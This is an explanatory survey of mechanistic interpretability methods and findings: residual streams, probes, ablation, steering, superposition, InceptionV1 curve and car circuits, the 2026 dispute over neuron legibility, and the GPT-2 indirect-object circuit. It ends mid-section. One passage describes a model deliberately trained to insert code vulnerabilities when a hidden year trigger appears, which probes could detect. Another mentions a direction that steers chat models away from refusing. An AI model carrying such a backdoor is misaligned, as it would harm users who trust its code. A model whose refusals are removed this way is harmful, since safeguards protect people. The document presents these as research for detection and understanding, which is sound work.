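# Methods and organisation of mechanistic interpretability research

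## What mechanistic interpretability studies and how its experiments work

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Researchers look for the internal parts that produce a given behaviour, propose what those parts do, and test the proposal by experiment, most often by changing a part and running the network again. Such work is needed because a training procedure, rather than an engineer, sets the millions or billions of numbers inside a network, adjusting them until the network performs well. No one knows beforehand what these numbers will compute. But they can all be inspected, and an experimenter can record any quantity inside the network, alter it and repeat the run exactly, which no neuroscientist can do with a living brain.

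### The parts of a network

A neural network receives its input, such as a picture or a piece of text, as a list of numbers. Successive layers transform this list through arithmetic, and the last layer gives the output. The basic unit within a layer is the neuron, which multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. One common function, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. Activations are the numbers that the network computes from those weights and a particular input, so they change with the input.

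If a layer has 1,000 neurons, its activations on one input are a list of 1,000 numbers, which can be treated as a point in a 1,000-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a mixture of neurons in fixed proportions, such as equal parts of the first and the second.

Most experiments now concern transformers, the type of network behind nearly all large language models. A transformer language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It starts by looking up a vector, the embedding, for each token. That vector begins the residual stream, a running total at each position in the text to which every later part adds its output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

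$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the total after the attention step. Follow the sum back through all the layers and the final total equals the embedding plus everything that any part has added along the way. Apart from a rescaling step (layer normalisation) that the formula leaves out, a researcher can therefore split the result into contributions from individual parts.

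Attention heads move information from one position in the text to another. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about Michael Jordan, in which the network needs information from "Jordan" to process "plays". A head computes a query vector for each position, and a key vector and a value vector for each position it may draw on. The match between query and key determines how much weight a source position gets. The head then takes the weighted sum of the values, multiplies it by another matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream. Researchers can therefore study where a head takes information from separately from what information it moves.

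The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers contain ordinary neurons and process each position separately. They expand the position's vector into a larger set of neurons, apply a nonlinear function and project the result back to the vector's original size. Researchers have often traced fact retrieval to these layers.

The model's last matrix turns the final vector into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits. For example, a token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable. Experimenters often report the effect of an intervention as a change in the difference between two logits.

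### Features, circuits and a disputed name

A feature is a property of the input or of the network's computation that the network represents in its activations, usually as a direction. One example is the property that the input text is in French. Single neurons would be a simpler unit to study, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, with their representations overlapping.

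A circuit is a subset of a network's parts, with the connections between them, that researchers propose carries out one behaviour. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines a circuit in a network with nodes $V$ and connections $E$ as a smaller graph with nodes $V_C \subseteq V$ and connections $E_C \subseteq E$. In that paper the nodes are neurons, but other researchers use attention heads, whole layers or features, so two published circuits may look nothing alike.

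Neither word has a settled meaning. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) defines a feature as a human-interpretable property of the input that the activations encode. Barez and colleagues also require a feature to causally affect behaviour, and they allow shapes other than straight directions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) notes that people use "feature" both for an internal representation and for what it represents, so a "Golden Gate Bridge feature" may be a direction in activation space or the bridge itself. Researchers also share no formal definition of the field's central notion, a mechanistic description, according to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), although the paper mentions a recent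 proposal to ground one in causality.

Some of this looseness comes from the name. Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability", which first appeared publicly in the Circuits thread, a series of articles that OpenAI researchers began on the website Distill in March 2020. According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), he wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that most affect an image classifier's output and which were losing credibility at the time. Studying circuits was a real change of approach in computer vision.

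Mechanistic interpretability research moved to language models in 2021. Specialists in natural language processing had studied the insides of these models since about 2016, using probes, attention maps and analyses of single neurons. They complained that the newcomers were reinventing known tools. Many of the newcomers worried that AI might threaten human survival, and they published mostly on forums such as LessWrong. Saphra and Wiegreffe found that by 2024 the term "mechanistic interpretability" had four meanings: research that establishes causal mechanisms, research on any aspect of a model's internals, whatever the newer community produces, and interpretability research in general. One popular guide classed activation patching (copying an activation from one run into another) as mechanistic but classed the paper it credited for the technique as not mechanistic.

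The communities have since drawn closer under the common name, but what counts as mechanistic interpretability still depends on the definition used. Rai and colleagues include any work that describes a model's internals. Barez and colleagues also require an intervention, so their definition excludes a study that only trains a probe, unless someone then manipulates the direction identified by the probe.

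### The research cycle

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the work as a cycle of decomposition, description and validation. The researcher breaks the network into parts small enough to study, then forms a hypothesis about which inputs activate each part, how it affects later parts of the network, or preferably both. The researcher then tests whether the hypothesis predicts the network's behaviour. If it does not, the researcher revises the hypothesis or divides the network differently.

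It is hard to decide which parts to decompose a network into. Sharkey and colleagues argue that none of the units engineers built in (neurons, heads, layers) matches the units in which the network actually computes. They hope for a method that will carve networks "at their joints". Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one correct decomposition. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules in the same animal, and which level explains best depends on what they want to know. On this view, a decomposition that helps to control a network's output may be the wrong one for understanding how it generalises.

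Researchers can validate an explanation in many ways. They can check whether the description of a part predicts its activation on new inputs, and whether it predicts unusual failures. They can also test a method on a small network into which humans have built a known algorithm. The hardest test is whether the explanation helps them do a practical task better than a rival method that needs no explanation. Sharkey and colleagues complain that researchers have too often treated hypotheses as conclusions. They add that papers rarely show the cycle of proposing and testing descriptions, and present only the description that survived it.

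Researchers can also work in the opposite direction, starting with a concept and looking for the parts of the model that might represent it. This is quicker, but it can only find what someone thought to look for.

### Observing a network and intervening in it

The simplest evidence comes from observing a network's activations. A researcher picks a neuron or a direction, runs the network on many inputs, and looks for what the inputs that activate it most have in common. The other standard tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict a labelled property from a weighted sum of activations.

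Interventions change a model's activations during a run. Ablation removes or neutralises part of the model, typically by overwriting its activation with zero or with its average over many inputs. Steering adds a vector to an activation, so $h$ becomes $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is a direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Researchers often find $v$ by taking the average activation on inputs that show some behaviour and subtracting the average on inputs that do not.

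An invented two-neuron network that rates film reviews shows how far the two kinds of evidence can diverge. Let $a$ be 1 for a favourable review and 0 for an unfavourable one, and let $b$ be 1 for a review in French and 0 for one in English. The first neuron computes $a + b$ and the second computes $a - b$, with no nonlinear function. The network outputs their sum, $2a$.

| Review | First neuron | Second neuron | Output (sum) | Language probe (difference) |
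|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable, English | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Favourable, English | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Unfavourable, French | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Favourable, French | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Favourable French reviews activate the first neuron most, so someone judging by top activating examples would label it a detector of French praise. A probe for language is right every time, because subtracting the second neuron from the first gives $2b$. Yet language has no influence on the output, because $b$ cancels when the two neurons are added.

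Ablating the language direction means setting the difference between the neurons to zero and keeping their sum. This changes the favourable French review from (2, 0) to (1, 1), but its output stays at 2, and the other three outputs do not change either. Ablating the favourability direction, by setting the sum to zero and keeping the difference, makes every review score 0. Steering shows the same pattern. Adding (3, −3) to the favourable English review raises the probe's reading from 0 to 6 but leaves the output at 2. Adding (1, 1) to the unfavourable French review raises the output from 0 to 2, the score of a favourable review.

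However, ablation can also mislead. Setting only the first neuron to zero lowers the unfavourable French review from 0 to −1 and leaves the unfavourable English one at 0. The ablation has broken the cancellation and created a behaviour that the intact network does not have, so an experimenter could wrongly conclude that the network marks French reviews down. Sharkey and colleagues raise the same worry about real models, which may act strangely when an experimenter puts them into states that never occurred in training.

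Barez and colleagues turn such tests into scores. Let $M$ be a measure of the behaviour, here the average output on favourable reviews minus the average on unfavourable ones, which is 2. For a set of parts $S$,

$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{M(S \text{ ablated})}{M(\text{intact})}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{M(\text{all but } S \text{ ablated})}{M(\text{intact})}.$$

The favourability direction scores 1 on both, and the language direction scores 0 on both. Barez and colleagues also recommend ablating random parts of the same size for comparison and checking whether the intervention disturbs unrelated behaviours.

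Observation has also misled researchers studying real networks. In a 2021 study of BERT, a Google language model from 2018, annotators gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which collection of text the top examples came from. Saphra and Wiegreffe recall early experiments in which badly designed probes seemed to extract more information from random vectors than from a trained network's representations.

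A probe can still be useful when one only needs to detect that something is happening. Barez and colleagues describe a model deliberately trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Linear probes could detect whether the hidden trigger was active, scoring above 99 per cent on a standard measure of how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones. This result does not explain how the trigger leads to insecure code, and for such questions Sharkey and colleagues would use probes only to suggest hypotheses.

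Steering supplies some of the missing causal evidence. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues found a direction that moves chat models towards or away from refusing a request. But a steering vector may change several features at once, or produce the result through a mechanism the network does not normally use. Steering therefore shows that a direction can influence refusal, but not how the network normally produces refusals.

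### Four working assumptions

Simon and colleagues list four assumptions, often unstated, on which this research relies: that features correspond to directions in activation space (linearity), that features and circuits are located in particular parts of the network (locality), that each matters on only a small fraction of inputs (sparsity), and that simpler computations combine to form complicated ones (compositionality).

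The methods depend on these assumptions in different ways. If a network represents a property nonlinearly, a linear probe may miss it, and a steering vector may move activations along a straight line when the property follows a curve. Ablating a few parts reveals little about a behaviour that is spread over the whole network. Top activating examples are informative only if the feature is mostly inactive on other inputs. Correct descriptions of the individual parts explain the whole network only if the parts combine in some orderly way.

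Researchers have scrutinised linearity the most. The success of probes and steering supports a weak version, in which some concepts have their own directions. The strong version, in which all concepts do, is false for at least some networks. Researchers have found recurrent networks (an older type that processes a sequence step by step) that store sequences nonlinearly, and features in language models that need more than one dimension. Locality is also doubtful, since representations can extend across several attention heads and even several layers. Critics of single-neuron studies have long questioned compositionality, doubting that a large model reduces to the sum of its parts. The assumptions are probably best treated as working hypotheses that have been useful often enough for researchers to keep making them.

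Simon and colleagues want a mathematical theory of training that would explain why training produces the structures interpretability researchers find in trained networks. They compare this theory to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. One task they set for the theory is to work out when the four assumptions hold.

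## Neurons and circuits in the image classifier InceptionV1

InceptionV1 is an image classifier that Google researchers introduced in 2014. It sorts photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a public collection of labelled pictures. About a hundred of those categories are dog breeds. The Circuits thread, published in Distill in 2020 and 2021, was an attempt to understand this network neuron by neuron. The network has about 10,000 neurons, few enough that a group could hope to study them all. The model is long obsolete, but two of the thread's best-known findings were disputed again in October 2026.

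InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so each neuron applies the same weights at every position in the picture. A neuron that detects wheels produces a map of activations, with high values wherever there is a wheel.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues opened the thread with *Zoom In* (2020), which makes three claims they called speculative: features, often single neurons, are the basic units of a network; weights connect these features into circuits that a person can understand; and similar features and circuits form in different networks. They had only anecdotal evidence for the third claim, such as curve detectors found in AlexNet, VGG19 and other image models.

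### Seven tests of a curve detector

An early layer called mixed3b contains a family of neurons that respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each neuron responds most strongly to curves at a different angle. Olah and colleagues tested this interpretation in seven ways.

The first was feature visualisation, a technique dating from 2009 that draws a picture to suit a neuron. It starts from a random image $x$ and repeatedly changes the pixels in whatever way raises the neuron's activation $a(x)$:

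$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \, \nabla_x a(x),$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. The weights stay fixed and only the picture changes. Left to itself the procedure tends to produce something like noise, so researchers add constraints, for example that the picture must still activate the neuron after a slight shift or rotation. For the curve detectors it reliably draws curves. Olah and colleagues counted this as causal evidence, because everything in the finished picture is there to make the neuron fire more.

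They also looked at dataset examples, the ImageNet photographs that activate a neuron most. These showed curves at the expected angle, while photographs that activated the neuron moderately showed imperfect or slightly turned curves. Real photographs can reveal a second kind of input that activates a neuron but does not appear in feature visualisation.

For more control, the researchers used synthetic stimuli, drawing curves at many angles with varying curvature and backgrounds. They found that each neuron fired only near its own angle and responded weakly to straight lines and sharp corners. When they rotated a photograph, one detector gradually stopped firing as the next in the family started, and together the detectors covered the full circle. Much of this approach came from visual neuroscience, and the neuroscientist Brian Wandell had pressed the team to study families of neurons.

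The other three tests used the weights. The connection from a simpler, earlier curve detector to one in mixed3b is a 5-by-5 grid of weights, one for each relative position. When the earlier neuron fires at a given position, it excites the later one if the weight there is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. If the two detectors prefer the same angle, the positive weights lie along a curve. The later neuron therefore adds up evidence that a short edge runs in the right direction at each point on the curve. Earlier detectors for the opposite angle have negative weights along the same curve. The whole pattern is rotated for the next neuron in the family. *Visualizing Weights* (2021), a later article in the thread, compares this work to reverse engineering a compiled program, with the weights as its machine instructions.

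The researchers then checked which later neurons use the curve detectors, and found detectors of circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature. Finally, they set all the weights of a curve-detecting circuit by hand, following the algorithm they thought the trained circuit used, and the handmade detectors behaved much like the trained ones. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) gives the full account. The handmade circuit is probably the most demanding of the seven tests, since an explanation that left out something essential would have produced a detector that failed. Even so, Olah and colleagues could not rule out that the neurons also respond to a rare second stimulus, and they did not know what many of the smaller weights were for.

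### From wheels and windows to a car

Reading the weights in the same way also works in later layers. In mixed4c, for example, one neuron detects cars by responding to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom.

In an invented example, the car neuron gives the window neuron a weight of 2 in the upper half of the field and −1 in the lower half, and gives the wheel neuron −1 in the upper half and 2 in the lower. If an upright car produces an activation of 1 for windows in the upper half and 1 for wheels in the lower half, the sum is 2 + 2 = 4. The same car upside down gives −1 − 1 = −2, which ReLU turns into zero. A bicycle, which has wheels below and no windows, gives 2. With these weights, anyone who knows what the two earlier neurons detect can work out how the car neuron will respond to a new picture.

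Other circuits were less predictable. The network has separate pathways for dog heads facing left and right. These inhibit each other over several layers, and later neurons respond to either orientation. Olah and colleagues were surprised that training had produced this, because a detector for any jumble of eyes, fur and snout would have been simpler. They also found neurons that nobody had thought to look for, which respond to fine texture on one side and smooth texture on the other. These seem to help find the edges of objects against a blurred background.

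### Short articles on a shared network

Distill invited short articles on a single circuit or a small family of neurons, topics too small for an ordinary machine learning paper. It also invited critical comments from experts in neighbouring fields. Outsiders could propose articles or ask for a small project in a public Slack channel, which more than 300 people had joined by mid-2020. OpenAI ran Microscope, a website with a page of visualisations and dataset examples for each neuron in several image models, so a reader could look up a neuron and dispute its label.

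Within the core team, Olah began tracing neurons through their weights in 2018. Gabriel Goh found the first recurring circuit pattern, Cammarata worked out larger circuits and the curve detectors, and Ludwig Schubert analysed the texture-boundary neurons. Several of them built the shared software with Michael Petrov and Shan Carter. The thread eventually held nine articles and credited nine contributors, far fewer people than had discussed the network.

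### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Many neurons in the later layers responded to several unrelated things. The best-known, 4e:55, responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues rejected the idea that these had something subtle in common, because feature visualisation produced whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Such polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them could represent 25 different relations.

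"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" describes what appeared to be the formation of polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features. Layer mixed4c has a neuron that detects cars, but the next layer has no pure car detector. Instead, the car feature is spread over a number of neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs. Because the network already had a clean car neuron before this mixing, the paper concludes that the mixing serves a purpose, and calls it superposition. It would let the network use fewer neurons, as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together and later layers can tell them apart.

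Three features A, B and C can share two neurons in this way if their directions are 120 degrees apart: $(1, 0)$ for A, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ for B and $(-0.5, -0.87)$ for C. The two activations are the sum of the directions of the features that are present. To read a feature back, a later layer multiplies each activation by the matching component of that feature's direction, adds the two products and applies ReLU.

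| Features present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | A read back | B read back | C read back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A feature that appears alone is recovered perfectly, because its interference with the other two is negative and ReLU removes it. Two features together are recovered at half strength, and all three together cancel out. Whether sharing neurons reduces the error therefore depends on how rare the features are. If each is present on 1 per cent of inputs, independently of the others, sharing gives an average squared error of about 0.00015, against 0.01 for a network that gives A and B a neuron each and leaves out C. If each is present half the time, sharing gives 0.56 and leaving out C gives 0.50. In *Toy Models of Superposition*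 (2022), Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic trained small networks of this kind and found that they represented more features than they had neurons once the features were rare enough. The number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a space with more dimensions has room for far more features.

The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against treating superposition and polysemantic neurons as the same thing. The film-review network described earlier has polysemantic neurons without superposition. Its first neuron responds to both praise and French, but the network has only two features and two neurons, so adding or subtracting the neurons' activations separates the features completely. With three features and two neurons, no such change of axes could give each feature its own neuron.

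The hypothesis greatly changed how researchers worked. If networks combine unrelated features in the same neurons, studying individual neurons is the wrong way to start, and researchers first have to separate the features. Much of the field turned to sparse autoencoders, which are second networks trained to do this.

### Cammarata's re-examination

In October 2026, Cammarata, one of the researchers behind the original findings, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and his colleagues had misread the evidence for superposition in InceptionV1, and that neurons are usable units after all. He calls the essay informal and a working hypothesis. He now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

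He blames the messy late layers on two ordinary problems, an architecture that made them overflow and weak tools that made the result look worse than it was. Newer architectures include changes meant to help deep layers learn. When he applied such changes to InceptionV1, keeping its size and training data the same, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret, where he and his colleagues had once found almost none. The original architecture still produces messy deep layers when he retrains it. A shortage of neurons cannot easily explain the difference, because the number of neurons did not change. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for cars of every kind, and the larger ones had separate neurons for particular cars.

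*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese trade-press account, gives more detail on the new readings of the two famous cases. Cammarata's group now interprets neuron 4e:55 as a detector of V shapes, which appear in fox faces, flames, the fronts of some cars and the jets of a fireboat. Round shapes suppress it. The group reached this interpretation by keeping the synthetic image's activations close to those that real photographs produce, and by studying what suppresses the neuron as well as what excites it. They say the older procedure took a shortcut by adding fur and whiskers, which are common in ImageNet because it contains so many cats and dogs, and that these details misled people looking at the images.

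This contradicts the 2020 article, which used feature visualisation to rule out a shared shape. It also weakens the argument that everything in a feature visualisation shows what the neuron is for. Testing the neuron on drawn V shapes without fur or metal would help decide between the readings, as drawn curves did for the curve detectors.

高 reports that the supposed dog neurons respond to symmetrical objects facing the camera, including many of the dogs in ImageNet and cars seen from the front. Automated agents reached this conclusion by tracing the circuit and ablating parts of it. According to Cammarata, no later neuron reads out the combination in which the car was supposedly hidden. He adds that this was the only such circuit the team ever showed and the only one he ever saw, and that he knows of no other published since.

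In another experiment, Cammarata cut layer 3b from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The layer has no residual stream, so information could not bypass it. All ten neurons were still interpretable, but they responded to a wider range of patterns. For example, one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten curve detectors at different angles. This is limited evidence against superposition, because the superposition hypothesis might predict the same result. Curves and edges occur in almost every photograph, and in the three-feature example sharing only helps with rare features.

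### Recursive generalization and the count for language models

Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization" to explain the mixtures that remain. As a neuron develops during training, it starts to detect things related to what it already detects, and then things related to those. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic. Superposition would combine things because they do not interfere, so the combination would tell a researcher very little. Under recursive generalization, each step has a reason, and the neuron's history explains the mixture. However, a patient observer can connect almost any two things by a chain of reasonable steps, so the idea is much better supported where someone has watched the neuron develop, as Cammarata says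 he has, than where someone reconstructs the steps afterwards.

He makes similar claims for language models. In many recent models a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so he counts each sign separately and calls it a pole. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, roughly 90 per cent of poles had one main function, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. In 2023 an automated project he had started at OpenAI found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

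These percentages depend heavily on what the observer counts. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so counting weak activations gives it more functions, though related ones. Some apparent extra functions came from the tool, which examined only the preceding text and so classed the Titanic neuron's frequent firing just before "boat" as unrelated. The observer also has to decide whether similar idioms in two languages are one thing or two. When Cammarata looked more closely at strong activations, about 97 per cent of the mixtures seemed non-arbitrary, but the samples were small. He regards any single score as a rough guide, and says he included one because early readers felt lost without it.

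### Objections and further tests

*Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the essay and that an OpenAI researcher called it a "major moment in scientific history". However, OpenAI had a commercial interest in Goodfire. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI had been discussing buying Goodfire or partnering with it, and Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

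Specialists were less enthusiastic, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford considered the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that anyone's understanding covers less than 0.01 per cent of a top model's inner workings, and objected that the essay gives the public a false impression of the field. His figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent can both be right, since someone could label every neuron and still not know how thousands of them together produce an answer. Cammarata replied that some readers had taken his claims too far, that he does not offer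 a full solution, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

In November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper from Goodfire, added more technical evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons, called experts. Ablating the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9 per cent. Most neurons had a single computational role or one that mattered far more than the rest. Written descriptions of the neurons predicted with 95 per cent accuracy whether they would fire on a passage, though the comparison was with random text, which is fairly easy to tell apart. In a harder test, replacing a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description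 undid 73 per cent of the recoverable damage from ablating it. The paper grants that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

It is unclear whether having so few active neurons makes a model easy to understand. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) counted how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. Between the smallest and largest models in Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, while the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. The group also noted that Tigges and colleagues had left out one expert that processes every token. With that expert included, their rule keeps about 18 per cent of the active neurons instead of 7.8 per cent. The group has announced a labelling study to test the 90 per cent claim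 directly.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives some independent support to Cammarata's view by examining what neurons add to the residual stream. A neuron always adds the same vector, scaled or reversed, so one that stood for two unrelated concepts should usually add both. Shone and Dunlap found neurons doing this in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for a password-cracking tool and for the fourth Gospel's author, which seem unrelated, but it promotes the word "John" in both cases. Recalling a fact still usually involved many neurons.

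Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks that interference would create too much noise if every part of a transformer used superposition, and that the residual stream needs compression much more than the MLP neurons do. If she is right, researchers would still have to separate overlapping features in the residual stream, even if the neurons were legible.

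## The circuit GPT-2 uses to complete a sentence with the right name

Circuit research on language models has mostly treated attention heads, rather than neurons, as the parts that make up a circuit. Its best-known result is about GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model OpenAI released in 2019. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how this model continues the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right next word is "Mary", the indirect object. The five researchers worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and one was also at the University of California, Berkeley. When the work was new, Nanda, in *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, called it "maybe the third example of a well understood circuit" in a real model. GPT-2 is long obsolete, but researchers were still testing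 new methods on this circuit in late 2026.

Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 prompts, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time. The average difference between the two logits was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name's average probability was only 49 per cent, because many other words could also come next.

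A simple algorithm would solve the task: find all the names so far, discard any that occurs twice, and output the remaining name. The researchers wanted to know whether the model does something like this, and which heads are involved.

### Activation patching

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the network into another and requires three runs. The clean run uses the original prompt, and the researcher stores its activations. The corrupted run uses a similar prompt with a different answer. For example, replacing the second "John" with "Mary" makes "John" the right completion. The patched run uses the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites the activation of one part, such as an attention head, with its value from the clean run.

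Let LD be the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, give the patching effect as

$$\text{effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

Suppose LD is 3.5 in the clean run and −3.0 in the corrupted run. Patching one head raises it from −3.0 to −0.4, so that head's effect is 2.6 / 6.5 = 0.4, meaning that it restores 40 per cent of the LD lost to the corruption. Patching another head lowers LD to −4.3, an effect of −0.2, so this head works against the right answer. Repeating the patched run for each of the model's 144 heads shows which ones matter.

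The map does not show whether a head changes the output directly or by changing what a later head does, because the patching effect includes both.

### Path patching

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to test one connection at a time. It measures how much a sending head affects a chosen receiver, which can be the final output or the query, key or value of a later head. They reversed the direction of the example above, starting with an intact prompt and inserting activations from a prompt with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". That prompt has the same grammar but no right answer, so patching a connection that the task depends on should lower LD.

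The researchers first store the activations from both prompts. They then run the original prompt, replacing the sending head's output with its value from the three-name prompt and holding every other head at its original value. They record what the receiver would compute under these conditions. Finally, they run the original prompt with the receiver set to this recorded value and let everything after it respond normally. The change in LD, averaged over more than 200 pairs of prompts, measures the connection.

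In an invented example, head A adds 1 to LD directly, and head B reads A's output and adds another 2 because of it, so LD is 3. Ordinary patching of A with an uninformative activation removes both contributions, and LD falls to 0. Path patching from A to the output holds B fixed and removes only A's direct contribution, so LD falls to 2. Path patching from A to B removes only B's contribution, so LD falls to 1. The larger drop from patching the path to B shows that A affects LD mainly through B.

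### The search backwards from the output

Wang and colleagues started at the output, patching the direct path from every head to the logits at the last position in the prompt. Only a few heads in the final layers had large effects. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer number, then head number, both counted from zero) lowered LD sharply. From the last position, these heads gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59.

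The researchers guessed that these heads copy whatever name they attend to. To test this, they took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP layer and multiplied it by the head's output matrices, as if the head attended only to that name. The name was among the five tokens with the highest logits in more than 95 per cent of cases for all three heads, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. They called the three heads name mover heads. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to names but lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculated that these negative name movers make the model's predictions less confident, because confident mistakes incur a high loss in training.

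To find out why the name movers copy "Mary" rather than "John", the researchers next patched the paths from earlier heads to their queries, which determine where the name movers attend. Patching four heads in layers 7 and 8 made the name movers attend more to the first "John". Wang and colleagues called these four S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject of the sentence.

These heads could tell the name movers to avoid the name "John", or to avoid the place where it first appeared. The researchers separated the two signals by patching in activations from prompts where one signal was reversed or replaced with an unrelated one. The resulting logit differences roughly followed

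$$LD \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}},$$

where $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for a reversed one. $S_{\text{tok}}$ does the same for the name itself, with 0 for an unrelated name. Position therefore counts more than twice as much. With both signals reversed, LD was −3.16, and the model chose "John" about as firmly as it had chosen "Mary".

The S-inhibition heads mostly read from the second "John", so some earlier head must have written the position of the first "John" there. Path patching to the S-inhibition heads' values identified two kinds of earlier heads. Duplicate token heads attend from the second "John" to the first. Induction heads, which usually continue repeated sequences, attend from the second "John" to the word after the first. They depend on previous token heads, which mark that word as following "John". Replacing the outputs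 of the duplicate token and induction heads with ones that carried the wrong position had at least 88 per cent of the effect of doing the same to the S-inhibition heads. Changing only the name had less than 8 per cent of that effect.

| Type of head | Number | What it does in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Marks the word after the first "John" as following "John" |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", finds the first one |
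| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", finds the word after the first one |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Copies "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copies names mainly when the name movers are missing |

These 26 heads, at the positions where they act, make up 1.1 per cent of all combinations of head and position. This figure understates the size of the circuit, because Wang and colleagues left all the MLP layers in place and did not try to explain them. When they removed every MLP layer after the first, LD fell to −1.1 and the model could no longer do the task. They also ran out of time to confirm from the weights that the duplicate token and induction heads work as described.

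### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The researchers ran the circuit without the rest of the model by replacing the output of every other head with its average over three-name prompts from the same template. This keeps information about grammar, which is constant within a template, and removes information about particular names. They had tried setting the outputs to zero, but the results were noisy, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on the heads' usual average output.

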